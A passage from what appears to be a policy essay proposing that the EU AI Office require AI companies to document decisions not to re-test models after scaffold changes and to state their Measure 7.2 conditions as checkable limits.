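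The flexible trigger seems right for now, but it is hard to defend having no record when a company decides not to test. Keeping one would take little work. Like a drug maker's annual report, it could list every scaffold change, with a sentence on why each was immaterial.

The AI Office may not need a new law to get this information. The Code already requires companies to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide them on request, and the Office can demand documents under the AI Act. It could ask each company to state its Measure 7.2 conditions as checkable limits on tools, permissions and tokens. It could also ask which changes the company has judged immaterial since its last report, and what margin it chose in advance for any comparison it ran.
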